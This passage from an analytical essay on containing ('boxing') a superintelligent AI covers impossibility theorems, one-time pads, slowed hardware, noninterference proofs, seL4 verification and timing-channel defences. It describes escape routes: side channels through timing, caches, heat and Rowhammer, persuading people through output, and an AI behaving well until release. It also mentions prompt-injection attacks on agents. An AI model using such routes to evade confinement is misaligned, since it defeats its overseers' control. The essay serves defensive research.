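Builders can avoid having to judge the outputs by not allowing any. Suppose a computer reads a program and an input from a disk, runs the program on that input, and sends the word "done" down a cable when the program finishes. No procedure can tell, for every possible disk, whether the word will be sent. If the builders remove the cable, the program is just as unpredictable, but nothing comes out, whatever is on the disk.

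If the builders load HaltHarm onto this machine, the call to HarmHumans() has nothing to act on. For this machine, then, the function Harm does exist, and it is a single line that returns "false" for every program and every input.

Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this case when they assume that a superintelligence has an operation that harms humans. The purpose of a box is to take that operation away. Their proof even relies on such a box. In step 3, they say that running T on I harms nobody because "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". (A Turing machine is the idealised computer that Turing used in his proof.) But T can be any program, including a superintelligent one, so if isolation makes T harmless, it would make a superintelligence harmless too.

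Real computers still have side channels, and a box with no output is of little use, but the halting problem is irrelevant to both.

### Real machines are finite

Turing's proof also requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *M* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*M* different states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2^*M* steps, it must have been in the same state twice, so it will loop forever. So the halting problem for that computer is decidable.

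This is little help in practice. A computer with only 300 bits of memory, enough for about 37 characters of text, has roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues also point out that checking a computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to check it. They suggest building AIs that are certain to halt within a manageable limit, for instance by adding a counter that forces a final state. A box can similarly have a timer that cuts the power, which stops the AI whatever it is computing, though it may have done harm by then.

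Gumbau Mezquita objects that finiteness helps only with a single fixed machine. No procedure can certify a property across all possible finite machines, and an AI that rewrites itself may become a different machine after the check. He proves that no general procedure can determine whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification.

A box weakens this objection. If an AI can rewrite its software but can't add hardware, all its later versions are still states of the same computer, and the 2^*M* states already include them. The builders can't feasibly check every state, but they don't need to if the rules of the box hold for any software. The AI can then rewrite itself without changing what the box lets out, as long as it can't rewrite the box too, which is why Schneider insists on isolating the monitor. Gumbau Mezquita himself lists boxing among the ways to deal with his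 result, though this means cutting the AI off from outside networks and machinery.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy makes a broader claim in *On Controllability of AI*, that no method, including boxing, can fully control advanced AI. He argues that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has shown that AI control is solvable. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he says developers will eventually have to face it. He thinks they can at best achieve "Safer AI", which he considers inadequate when human extinction is at stake.

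He in effect concedes CSER's point that the impossibility results do not cover every particular program. He writes that a program that plays tic-tac-toe can be verified from its source code and is "in every sense fully controllable". He also calls the control of deterministic systems, which always do the same thing given the same input, "theoretically solvable". This matters for boxing because builders can make an AI deterministic by fixing the random numbers it uses.

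Much of Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from how he defines the problem. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", so a box that lets out no information fails by definition, and he does not accept partial safety when human survival is at stake. Sawsan Haider, in a later paper on containment, sets a similar standard by defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. No box meets that standard, and no bank vault or nuclear reactor does either. Yampolskiy is right that a physical box will always leave some risk, but we can know that without a theorem, and theorems about halting don't measure whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion.

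*On Controllability of AI* also quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants a proof, but the proofs are about predicting programs, so his case against boxing is impossibility only in the second sense. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is also pessimistic but more restrained. It argues that computational limits make a general procedure for certifying alignment unlikely, but accepts that they do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

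### Deciding when to let it out

The theorem is a stronger argument against releasing an AI than against confining one. In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues start from a "best-case scenario" in which people have already contained a superintelligence perfectly and experts are testing it to decide whether to let it out. They ask whether the experts could be sure of deciding correctly. Once the AI is out, no box limits what its outputs can do, so its harmlessness depends on its behaviour, which is the subject of Rice's theorem.

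Testing can't close this gap. Gumbau Mezquita shows that for any checker that examines a fixed, finite set of inputs, some program behaves well on all of them and badly on the rest. Choosing the tests at random makes them harder to anticipate, but a program that misbehaves on one input in a billion would still pass a million random tests 99.9% of the time. An AI could be such a program if it recognised the conditions of its release and misbehaved only then. Builders might still be able to prove that a particular AI is safe, but if they can't, its good behaviour in the box is not enough to justify releasing it.

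## Security that does not depend on how clever the attacker is

A chess player who can force checkmate in two moves will win, even if the player is a child who has memorised the moves and the opponent is the world champion. Builders who want to contain an AI more capable than they are need to put it in a position like the champion's. The best case that they can do this goes as follows:

1. Some positions are lost against any opponent, so the winning side needs only enough skill to finish the game.
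2. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so the builders can rely on designs and proofs that they could not have invented.
3. The builders move first. Until they switch the AI on it does no thinking at all, and they can take as long as they like.
4. They can give up speed and features until the design is simple enough to understand completely.
5. They can therefore build a box that the AI cannot escape, however clever it is.

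Each premise is true of something, but the argument needs all of them to be true of the same box.

### Games that the better player cannot win

Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, as *Cognitive uncontainability* points out on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. The game has so few positions that a person can learn the right reply to every one.

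Chess has too many positions for that, but a big enough head start might make up for it. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur played ten games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which started without its queen. The amateur lost only one. Commenters on the post objected that Stockfish assumes its opponent will reply perfectly, so it doesn't set the traps that would beat an amateur.

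They were right. Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play people with some of its pieces missing, and it keeps the board complicated until they make mistakes. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games that the program started without a rook, against players from good club level to International Master. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In a later series of fast games, it started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) names several grandmasters who tried to beat it, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

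An extra rook is easily enough to win with correct play. But no player in Jerusalem won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some lost despite scoring over 90%. A winning position is therefore not much use to builders who have to play it out against a stronger opponent.

A weaker player has a better chance against a stronger one when there are few enough possible moves to check them all. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played about fifteen normal games of chess describes beating Leela on the ninth attempt, with Leela starting without its bishops and knights. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, the beginner could check every possible reply before making a move. The post's author agrees that the game is usually over by then, but warns that Leela had forced a stalemate a couple of times when the author got lazy.

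Unlike chess players, the builders of a box can make nearly all their decisions before they face their opponent. If they leave out a network cable, it stays missing, and nobody has to find the right response under pressure. The fewer decisions they leave for later, the less the box's security depends on their outthinking the AI.

Any real game can be influenced from outside the board. According to Arbital, the tic-tac-toe result holds only as long as the AI can't use its transistors as a radio to get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. *Rich domain*, a related article, ranks settings by how hard they are to search completely. It puts "logical tic-tac-toe", which consists only of the rules, at the bottom and real-world tic-tac-toe above chess and Go.

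### A cipher that no intelligence can break

Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, written for a Boston University course, proves that human ingenuity cannot break the one-time pad, which Gilbert Vernam patented in 1919. This refutes Edgar Allan Poe, an amateur cryptographer quoted in the notes, who believed that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve".

The sender and receiver share a secret key, a random string of bits as long as the message. To encrypt, the sender compares the message with the key one bit at a time, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If the message is 101 and the key is 011, the encrypted message is 110. The receiver compares 110 with the key in the same way and gets back 101.

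Suppose an AI intercepts 110 and knows exactly how the method works, but doesn't have the key. For each of the eight possible messages, exactly one key would have produced what it intercepted:

| Possible message | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key that gives 110 | 110 | 111 | 100 | 101 | 010 | 011 | 000 | 001 |

The sender chose the key at random, so each key had a probability of 1/8. The AI therefore had a 1/8 chance of seeing 110, whatever the message was.

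Now suppose that the AI already had good reasons to think the message was 101, and gave that a probability of 60%. The probability that the message is 101 and the AI sees 110 is 0.6 × 1/8. The probability of seeing 110 at all is 1/8. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that the message is 101, given what the AI saw:

(0.6 × 1/8) ÷ (1/8) = 0.6

The AI is exactly as sure as it was before. The same calculation works for any message and any starting probability. It also works for a message of *n* bits if we replace 1/8 with 1/2ⁿ. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, called this property perfect secrecy in 1949.

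The proof does not depend on how intelligent the AI is. The AI can try all eight keys, but it will get all eight messages and have no reason to prefer one. A cleverer AI might have used other evidence to make a better guess beforehand, but the intercepted bits would not improve that guess either.

The guarantee holds only if the key is random, secret and never reused. If the sender encrypts a second message, 100, with the same key, the result is 111. The two encrypted messages differ only in their last bit, so the AI can infer that the originals do too.

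The key also has to be as long as the message, and Shannon proved that every cipher with perfect secrecy has this requirement. If there were only four possible keys, 110 could decrypt to at most four messages, and the AI could rule out the other four. Reyzin concludes that the security of any more efficient cipher has to depend on a limit on the attacker's computing power. The attacker's ability then matters again, because a cleverer attacker might find a shortcut that the designers missed.

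Builders could also scramble an AI's output with a one-time pad. If a device outside the AI's reach combines each three-bit output with a fresh random key, anyone without the key sees each of the eight possible patterns equally often, whatever the AI wrote. Even a superintelligence could not get a persuasive sentence to them through that device. But the AI might still send a signal through the timing or length of its messages, which the pad does not hide, and the builders would have to keep the key from anyone the AI might persuade.

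### Checking and finding

It takes some work to find two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is right. Similarly, a mathematical proof may take a genius to discover, but a short program can confirm that each step follows from the rules, no matter who wrote it.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases a whole safety strategy on this difference. Any AI system, even one that nobody understands, would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. Weaker builders could then benefit from a stronger AI's intelligence without trusting it. They could even ask one AI to design a box for another, and accept the design only if the proof passed.

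But checking is easy only when the question is precise. *Strong uncontainability*, another article on the limits of prediction, gives the example of someone from the tenth century who is handed the exact blueprint of an air conditioner. They would not expect it to cool a house, and they couldn't check whether it would, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity could drive a compressor.

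Builders could be in the same position with an AI's plans. A proof shows that a plan meets a written definition of "safe", and nobody can write a rule about an effect they don't know exists. Tegmark and Omohundro say that the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems" can be precisely modelled. That is plausible for a digital circuit but much less so for a society. A box needs the easier kind of proof, such as a proof that no signal can get from one part of a circuit to another. Engineers can already give such proofs for some small pieces of software and hardware.

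### The advantage of moving first

Before the AI runs, the ability gap doesn't matter, because an AI that isn't running can't think, however capable it would be. The builders can spend ten years on the design, throw it away and start again.

A much faster AI soon catches up on thinking time, so the builders waste their head start if they use it to make a puzzle that more thinking will eventually solve. They should use it to build defenses that more thinking cannot break. The one-time pad is one such defense. Students can learn its security proof in an afternoon, but an attacker who has only the encrypted message could not decipher it even with a million years of thought.

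Moving first also puts the builders at a disadvantage, because the AI can study the finished box for as long as it runs and needs to find only one flaw they missed. The builders can't count on keeping the design secret. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that designers should assume the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. Reyzin's notes make the same recommendation, partly because more people look for mistakes in a public design. This is good advice for builders, but it means their proof has to hold against an AI that has read it.

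Builders rarely have as much time as they want if a less careful competitor is working on the same kind of AI. They may also have to design the box before they know what it will hold. If the AI turns out to need a hundred times more hardware than they expected, they have to choose between waiting for a new design and extending the old one beyond what they proved secure.

### Slow builders and slow machines

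"Slow but secure" can mean that the builders take years over the design, or that the machine runs slowly and gives the AI less time to think. The builders can choose either one without the other.

If the AI thinks *r* times faster than its builders on ordinary hardware, and the box slows it down by a factor of *S*, it gets *r*/*S* days of thought for each day that passes outside.

| Slowdown *S* | AI a thousand times faster | AI a million times faster |
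|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years per day | 2,700 years per day |
| 100 | 10 days per day | 27 years per day |
| 1,000 | 1 day per day | 2.7 years per day |
| 10,000 | 2.4 hours per day | 100 days per day |

When *S* equals *r*, the builders and the AI think at the same speed, and when *S* is larger, the builders think faster. They can slow the AI by running it on old hardware, by running it under encryption, which is slow anyway, or by pausing it for most of the day.

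One commenter on the Stockfish experiment points out that a chess program has to wait for its opponent, whereas in real life a fast AI could make a thousand moves for each human one. A box that lets out one message a day and freezes the AI in between makes the AI wait its turn, as the chess program does.

Extra time helps the weaker side. Leela Chess Zero compares the program's results when it started without a rook in fast games, where its human opponents had a few minutes each, and in slow games, where they had an hour and a half. Its performance rating was about 600 points lower in the slow games, roughly the difference between a strong grandmaster and a good club player. But it still won more than three times as many slow games as it lost, even though it played its moves at fast-game speed.

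Slowing the AI does not narrow the quality gap. A plan that would take the AI an hour at full speed takes more than a year at a ten-thousandth of the speed, but the plan is just as good. The delay helps only if the builders can use that year to find the flaw the plan depends on, or at least to notice that the AI is working on a plan.

Lester Leong's *Slowed ASI* proposes running a superintelligence on hardware that nobody could speed up past a certain limit, such as computers that calculate with DNA or chemical reactions. Leong treats total intelligence as the product of quality, speed and the number of agents, so builders could raise the quality and lower the speed to compensate. He imagines a plant that takes 30 or 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity, which would give people decades to watch the theory develop.

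A reader replied that it would be easier to slow down an ordinary computer. Leong agreed that this was a good way to test the idea, but worried that an AI on ordinary hardware would find it easier to escape. He also doubted that old computers are slow enough, since calculators from the 1960s multiply faster than any person. The reader thought the main benefit of strange hardware was that the AI would find it hard to copy itself elsewhere, though it might still write a version of itself for ordinary hardware.

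A more basic weakness in Leong's plan is that he expects builders to train the AI on fast hardware and then move it to slow hardware. The AI would become capable while still running at full speed, so the builders would need an ordinary box just when they most wanted to avoid depending on one.

Leong later tested the effect of speed in *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* (2024), using StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides act continuously. GPT-3.5, a language model, played against the game's weakest built-in opponent, which follows a simple set of rules. At its normal response time of about six seconds, the model won all ten games. With an extra delay of 18 seconds it won seven out of ten, and with 31 seconds it lost every game. Leong says the model kept making sensible decisions, but too late to save its buildings.

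This shows that a slow player can lose to a stupid one in a game that punishes slow reactions. It is weak evidence about boxes, because a box doesn't act against the AI inside it. A boxed AI can take a year over its first move without losing anything by the delay. Leong himself rejects the idea that people could control a superintelligence just by running it on slower computers, since it would eventually find a way out. He hopes instead that slowing it down would let weaker minds supervise it. He leaves open whether any amount of time would be enough for them, and mentions the common reply that chimpanzees with a million years to think would not discover relativity.

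Bostrom discusses slow hardware as a form of "stunting", which means deliberately limiting an AI's abilities. According to the summary on IEET's website, he sees a dilemma in which an AI stunted too much is just another dumb piece of software, while one stunted too little can overcome its limits. The dilemma is less serious for speed than for memory or knowledge, because a slow AI can still be intelligent and is useless only for urgent work. Many people would wait a year for an AI to find a cure for a disease.

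### The design and the thing that was built

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that a guarantee applies to a description of a system, and the system people build to hold the AI may not match that description. The security proof for the one-time pad assumes that the keys are random bits, but it does not cover how people print them. In the 1940s a Soviet manufacturer printed some pages of its pads twice, and American codebreakers used the repeats to read secret messages, even though the proof was correct.

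The proof also covers only the stated property. An attacker who can alter an encrypted message in transit can flip any bit of the original without knowing what it says, even though the pad still keeps the message perfectly secret. Similarly, a proof that a circuit never sends data down a wire does not rule out data leaking through the heat the circuit gives off.

*On Controllability of AI* quotes a more radical version of this objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that even if someone designed a provably safe AI based on current physics, the proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". *Strong uncontainability* argues similarly that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, so it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

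The same article gives the good reply that people know some areas very well. Chemists can be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. New physics also tends to leave old predictions unchanged where people have already tested them. For example, bridges designed before relativity were still safe after it. An AI on a computer chip can use only modest energies and ordinary materials, and people have tested that part of physics most. Unknown physics is a real risk, but builders are much more likely to leave something familiar out of the description, such as a fan or a power cable.

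The natural remedy is to keep the box simple, because a short description leaves less room for omissions. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the view that proving anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems is probably impossible. But the AI itself needs a powerful computer, and a processor simple enough for its builders to understand fully may be too slow. Suppose a model needs a trillion calculations to produce one word, and the most complicated processor its builders fully understand does a hundred million a second. Each word would take nearly three hours, and a 400-word page would take more than six weeks.

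The builders could accept this for a few important questions. Otherwise they could let the AI use a fast computer that nobody fully understands, and keep only the barrier around it simple. This is much more practical, but the barrier then has to block everything a complicated machine might give off.

### Whether anything useful can be unhackable

A useful system might resist a far more capable attacker if its designers tightly limit the input the attacker controls. Many break-ins exploit a program that accepts complicated input, such as a document or a web page, and mishandles some of it. A receiver could instead accept one byte, ignore everything else, run a program fixed in permanent memory and reset itself afterwards. It would have only 256 possible inputs, and engineers could test every one before the AI exists. The AI could choose among those 256 results but couldn't produce any others,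 as long as the byte is all that gets through.

The AI's own computer cannot have this protection. Security engineers tell people never to run an attacker's code, but the purpose of a box is to run such code. Builders should therefore assume that the AI will take over the machine it runs on, and rely on the receiver and the walls instead.

Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* is much less hopeful. It proposes assuming at least a one in three chance that any superintelligence has strategies people can't foresee, unless its options are as limited as those of a machine that only reports which mathematical statements are provable. The figure is meant to make the claim precise and isn't a measurement, but the proposal shows how narrow an AI's options would have to be to count as safe by the article's standard. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether, under the best conditions,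 anyone could reasonably be closer to 20% or 80% confident that a sandbox without any rich output had contained an AI.

Both sides could be right about different parts of the system. A one-byte receiver is about as close to tic-tac-toe as a physical device can get, and there is no good reason to think a superintelligence could make it do something its builders had not foreseen. The effects of the byte are harder to bound, because it is useful only if somebody reads it and acts on it. At one byte a day, the AI could send 365 characters in a year, enough for a short paragraph of advice, and that advice could be a trap even if the receiver worked perfectly.

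## Proving that a box has no leaks

Engineers can test a receiver that accepts one byte by trying all 256 inputs. They can't test the rest of a box this way, because an AI can try any sequence of actions, of any length, and no list of tests can cover every sequence. A proof can cover them all, but the builders first have to state exactly what it means for a box not to leak.

### Noninterference

The usual way to state that a box has no leaks is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer presented in 1982, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference*. An AI does not interfere with an observer outside the box if nothing the AI does changes what the observer later sees.

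Older security rules governed who could read or write which files. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) objects that a system can fully obey such rules and still be obviously insecure. Noninterference isn't defined in terms of files or permissions, so it also covers channels nobody thought to write a rule about, as long as they end in something that counts as an output.

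Rushby treats a computer as a machine that is always in one of a set of states. If someone takes action *a* in state *s*, then step(*s*, *a*) is the next state and output(*s*, *a*) is the answer they get. A history, *h*, is a list of actions in order, and run(*h*) is the state the machine reaches if it starts fresh and carries them all out. For a box with one AI and one observer, purge(*h*) is the same history with all the AI's actions deleted. The box satisfies noninterference if, for every history *h* and every action *a* that the observer could take next,

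output(run(*h*), *a*) = output(run(purge(*h*)), *a*)

The left side of the equation is what the observer sees, and the right side is what the observer would have seen if the AI had done nothing. If the two are always equal, the observer can't even tell whether the AI is switched on. A monitor that watches a single run cannot enforce the equation exactly, because it compares two histories and only one of them happens.

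### One variable and two users

Suppose the AI and the observer share a machine with a single variable, *x*, which holds 0 or 1. Both can read it and write to it. The observer writes 0, the AI writes 1, and the observer reads *x* and gets 1. The observer would have got 0 if the AI had not acted, so the machine leaks. The AI can repeat this to send a message of any length, one bit at a time.

Adding a lock would not fix the leak. A user would have to take the lock before using *x*, and the machine would reset *x* to 0 whenever someone releases the lock, so neither user could read what the other wrote. But if the observer tried to take the lock while the AI was holding it, the observer would get "busy" instead of "done".

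Giving the AI and the observer separate variables, *x* and *y*, does work. However often the AI writes to *x*, the observer always reads back the last value that the observer wrote to *y*.

| Machine | History | Observer's last result | Same, without the AI's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared variable | Observer writes 0, AI writes 1, observer reads | 1 | 0 |
| Shared variable with a lock | AI takes the lock, observer tries to take it | "busy" | "done" |
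| A variable each | Observer writes 0, AI writes 1, observer reads | 0 | 0 |

### From single steps to every history

The last row of the table covers only one history, and there are infinitely many. Rushby proves an "unwinding theorem", a version of an earlier result by Goguen and Meseguer, that replaces them with three conditions on single steps. The engineers first decide when two states look the same to the observer. On the machine with two variables, they look the same if *y* has the same value in both, whatever *x* is. The engineers then have to show three things:

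1. If two states look the same, any action by the observer gives the same output in both. This holds because a read returns *y*, and *y* is the same.
2. If two states look the same, they still look the same after the same action happens in both. If the observer writes 1, for example, *y* becomes 1 in both.
3. An action by the AI never changes how the state looks to the observer. This holds because the AI can write only to *x*.

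We can show that these conditions are enough by running the real history and the purged one side by side from the same starting state. When the observer acts, the action happens in both runs, and by condition 2 they still look the same to the observer. When the AI acts, only the real run changes, and by condition 3 it still looks the same to the observer. However long the history is, the two runs end in states that look the same to the observer, so by condition 1 the observer's next action has the same result in both.

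On the machine with one variable, the proof fails at condition 3. The AI's write changes *x*, which the observer can read, so the states before and after the write can't count as looking the same. The failed step shows engineers where the leak is.

No box that lets out answers can satisfy the equation exactly. Most of Rushby's report covers a weaker policy that lets information pass from one side to the other only through chosen intermediaries. His example is a device that sends the body of each message through an encryption unit and the address through a bypass. In an AI box, the intermediary could be a filter. The proof would then show that the AI can reach the observer only through the filter. It would not specify what the filter must do, which Rushby calls "a separate problem" for such components.

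The weaker policy was hard to define. Rushby reports that Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was incorrect, that a method for verifying such systems had a subtle flaw, and that a later unwinding theorem by two other researchers was wrong. He had a computer check his own proof. These experts made mistakes about machines simple enough to describe on a page, so builders should expect to make similar ones.

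### A kernel with a proof

The main real system with a proof of this kind is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine, so one mistake in it can undermine everything else. The designers kept seL4 very small. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *seL4* that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, a language close to the processor's own. A program running on seL4 can act only through capabilities, which are tokens it cannot forge. Each gives the program a particular right over a particular thing, such as permission to read one region of memory.

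The first proof established functional correctness, which means that the C code always does what a written specification says. Klein and colleagues use a one-line program to show why testing can't establish this. The program divides *x* by *y* if *x* is smaller, and *y* by *x* otherwise. Testing it with 4 and 2, then with 8 and 16, exercises every line and every branch, and both tests pass. But if *x* is 0 and *y* is −1, the program divides by zero. A proof has to cover every pair of numbers, so it would expose this error.

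The proof rules out several classes of attack that depend on the kernel doing something its designers never intended, such as writing past the end of a list. It also shows that every request to the kernel eventually finishes.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, counted the work:

| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
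| Proving that the C code meets its specification | 20.5 |
| Proving the security properties | 4.1 |
| Proving that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

The team spent nine of the 20.5 years on general tools, and estimated that proving another kernel the same way would take about six. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the original proof covered 7,500 lines of C and would make a stack of paper half a metre high if printed. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that the proofs had grown to well over a million lines by 2023.

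Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, people using the kernel and adapting it to other processors had found 16 defects in the code. The proof revealed another 144.

The security proofs cover integrity, which means a program can change only what its capabilities allow, and confidentiality, a form of noninterference. Confidentiality was much harder to prove because a program can meet its specification and still leak. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a random-number generator specified only to return some integer. A version that returns somebody's secret password as an integer meets that specification. To exclude such cases, the seL4 team rewrote the kernel's specification so that it determined all visible behavior, which took a year and a half of work. They also had to change how the kernel shares out processor time, because its scheduling decisions could carry information.

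According to seL4's summary of its proofs, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This contrast is good evidence that the proofs work, since the same team wrote both the verified and the unverified code.

It is weaker evidence about a superintelligent attacker. According to the abstracts for the project's 2026 summit (seL4, 2026), Martin Dehnel-Wild of the software company Kry10 planned to argue that the goal of security is to make an attack so costly that adversaries go elsewhere. This works for a bank with less secure neighbours, but not for an AI in a box, which has no other target.

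### AI agents on seL4

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) applies the kernel to AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Alhindi built an accounts department for an imaginary small firm with five agents and five tools, and put each in its own compartment. The agent that reads suppliers' emails can't make payments, because it has no capability for the bank. Each payment takes two agents, one to approve it and one to make it.

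On a standard benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text that agents read, these limits cut the share of successful attacks from 48% to 7%. In a harsher test, where the attacker controlled the agent's code, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks. That test is closer to the case of an AI that wants to escape, and the 27% that the kernel missed is a lot. The kernel also can't stop an attack that stays within the agent's permissions, because it checks only whether an agent may use a function. For example, Alhindi notes that the approval agent can still approve a false invoice.

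The setup also didn't confine the AI itself. The model ran on a remote computer, and the agents reached it over the network through an unverified relay. Only the programs that acted on its decisions ran on seL4.

### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs hold. The hardware has to work as the model predicts. About 340 lines of assembler (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code have to be right. For one part of the argument about memory, the team says "you have to trust us" that it found all the necessary conditions, because the proof checker doesn't force it to.

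The proofs assume that devices with direct access to memory are either absent or well behaved, because such a device could overwrite the kernel. This assumption is especially awkward for an AI box because graphics processors, which run most AI, are devices of this kind. Builders could verify the software that controls the graphics processor or add hardware that restricts which memory it can reach, but that software or hardware would then become part of the trusted base. The proofs also cover only one processor core at a time, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a version for several cores as ongoing work.

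The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, which the team says is false. The proof rules out leaks through the places where the kernel stores data, but not leaks through timing.

A list like this is still valuable. The proof lets people looking for a flaw concentrate on a few short pieces of code and some claims about hardware instead of the whole kernel, but unfortunately it narrows the AI's search in the same way.

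### Processors that break the assumptions

Two discoveries showed how far real hardware can depart from the models. To save time, modern processors guess what a program will do next and start on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but even a processor working as designed leaves traces of the discarded work. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) reported that attackers could use these traces to read another program's entire memory, including its secrets, and that code on a web page could break out of the browser's sandbox in the same way.

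The other discovery, Rowhammer, concerns memory chips. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could, by repeatedly accessing one part of memory, change nearby data it had no permission to write. This happens because the memory cells are packed so closely that they disturb one another.

Spectre broke the assumption that a processor's discarded work has no visible effects, and Rowhammer broke the assumption that memory keeps what a program stores in it. Neither discovery revealed an error in a proof. Rowhammer is more alarming for a box, because an AI that can alter memory outside its compartment might alter the kernel, and then none of the proven properties would be guaranteed. Both flaws were in ordinary computers for years before anyone described them, so there may well be others.

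### What it costs to close timing channels

In 1975 Lipner thought that closing covert channels would slow a computer unreasonably. Recent work suggests that closing timing channels inside a processor now slows the computer only slightly.

These channels exist because programs share hardware that keeps traces of what they did. A cache, for example, is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If the AI fills the cache, the observer's program runs a little slower afterwards, and the AI can use that delay to send a message. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) describes an experimental version of seL4 that gives each program its own part of the larger caches and clears the smaller ones whenever the processor switches programs. Clearing a cache takes longer if the last program left more in it, which would be another signal, so the kernel always waits as long as the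 slowest possible clearing would take.

Without this protection, a program could send 395 bits a second just by choosing which requests to make to the kernel. With it, the measured leak fell from 0.79 bits per two-millisecond round to 0.0006, which Ge and colleagues count as closed or negligible. The remaining leak may be just measurement noise, but if it were real and the rounds kept the same pace, it would amount to 0.3 bits a second, or more than a megabyte a year. Measurement can't distinguish a closed channel from a very slow one, so builders who want to hold an AI for years need a proof.

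One cache on an Intel processor kept leaking about 0.05 bits per round. The leak mostly disappeared when the researchers switched off a feature that fetches data before programs request it. The kernel had no proper way to clear that feature's state.

| Work | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Ordinary Intel and Arm processors | 5.5% at worst in the full test, none for some programs |
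| Wistoff and Schneider | Simple processor with a new clearing instruction | About 2% |
| Wistoff and colleagues | Faster processor with a similar instruction | 1.0% |

*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff and Schneider, 2022) describes an instruction that clears all the hidden state in a processor core at once. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) extends the idea to a core that reorders its work to run faster. Builders who would accept a machine a hundred times slower can easily tolerate a slowdown of a few per cent, but they need a processor that has the instruction.

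Proving that the protection works is harder than building it. Timing depends on the exact order in which a processor uses its memory, and manufacturers deliberately leave that order unspecified. Buckley and colleagues therefore list every address that a program might access and reason about all possible orders. If the addresses stay within the program's own part of memory and the hardware meets a stated contract, no order of use can carry a signal to another program. So far the method covers only a single core with completely isolated compartments. According to the 2026 seL4 summit abstracts, work to connect it to the kernel's C code was still under way.

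Builders can also give the AI a computer to itself. Cloud companies lack this option because, as Ge and colleagues explain, cloud computing depends on customers sharing processors. If the observer uses a separate computer, the AI can't slow the observer down through a shared cache. It can still vary when its messages arrive, so the device between the two computers has to release them at fixed times. That device could be much simpler than a kernel, and the builders could concentrate their proofs on it. Leaks through heat, radiation and power use would still be possible, because proofs about software don't cover them.

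### Proof as a basis for AI safety

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend machine-checked proof from kernels to everything an advanced AI does. Their proposal is one version of a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. Its three parts are a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within the model. In Rushby's work, these correspond to the machine's states and steps, the equation, and the unwinding proof.

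Critics of the programme focus on the model, because nobody has a precise model of a hospital or a stock market. A single computer is far easier to model, but even the seL4 team, which works on one, concedes that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. Proving things about each part of a system also doesn't automatically prove them about the whole. Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta writes in her abstract for the 2026 summit that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability", because each component can behave exactly as proved while the system remains unpredictable.

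Supporters reply that a guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. It could be an upper limit on the probability of harm, calculated from a model that includes its own uncertainty. This is more realistic, but the limit is only as good as the model, which gives no probability to possibilities the modellers never considered. Supporters also say that AI can do much of the work of building models and writing proofs. Recent results suggest they are right about the proofs, but an AI-written model of society would be very hard for people to check.

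The criticism is much less damaging to proofs about boxes, because they need only a model of a machine. Proving noninterference also doesn't require a definition of harm. Boxes are therefore one of the most promising uses for the programme's methods, even if its larger ambitions fail.

### Proofs written by an AI

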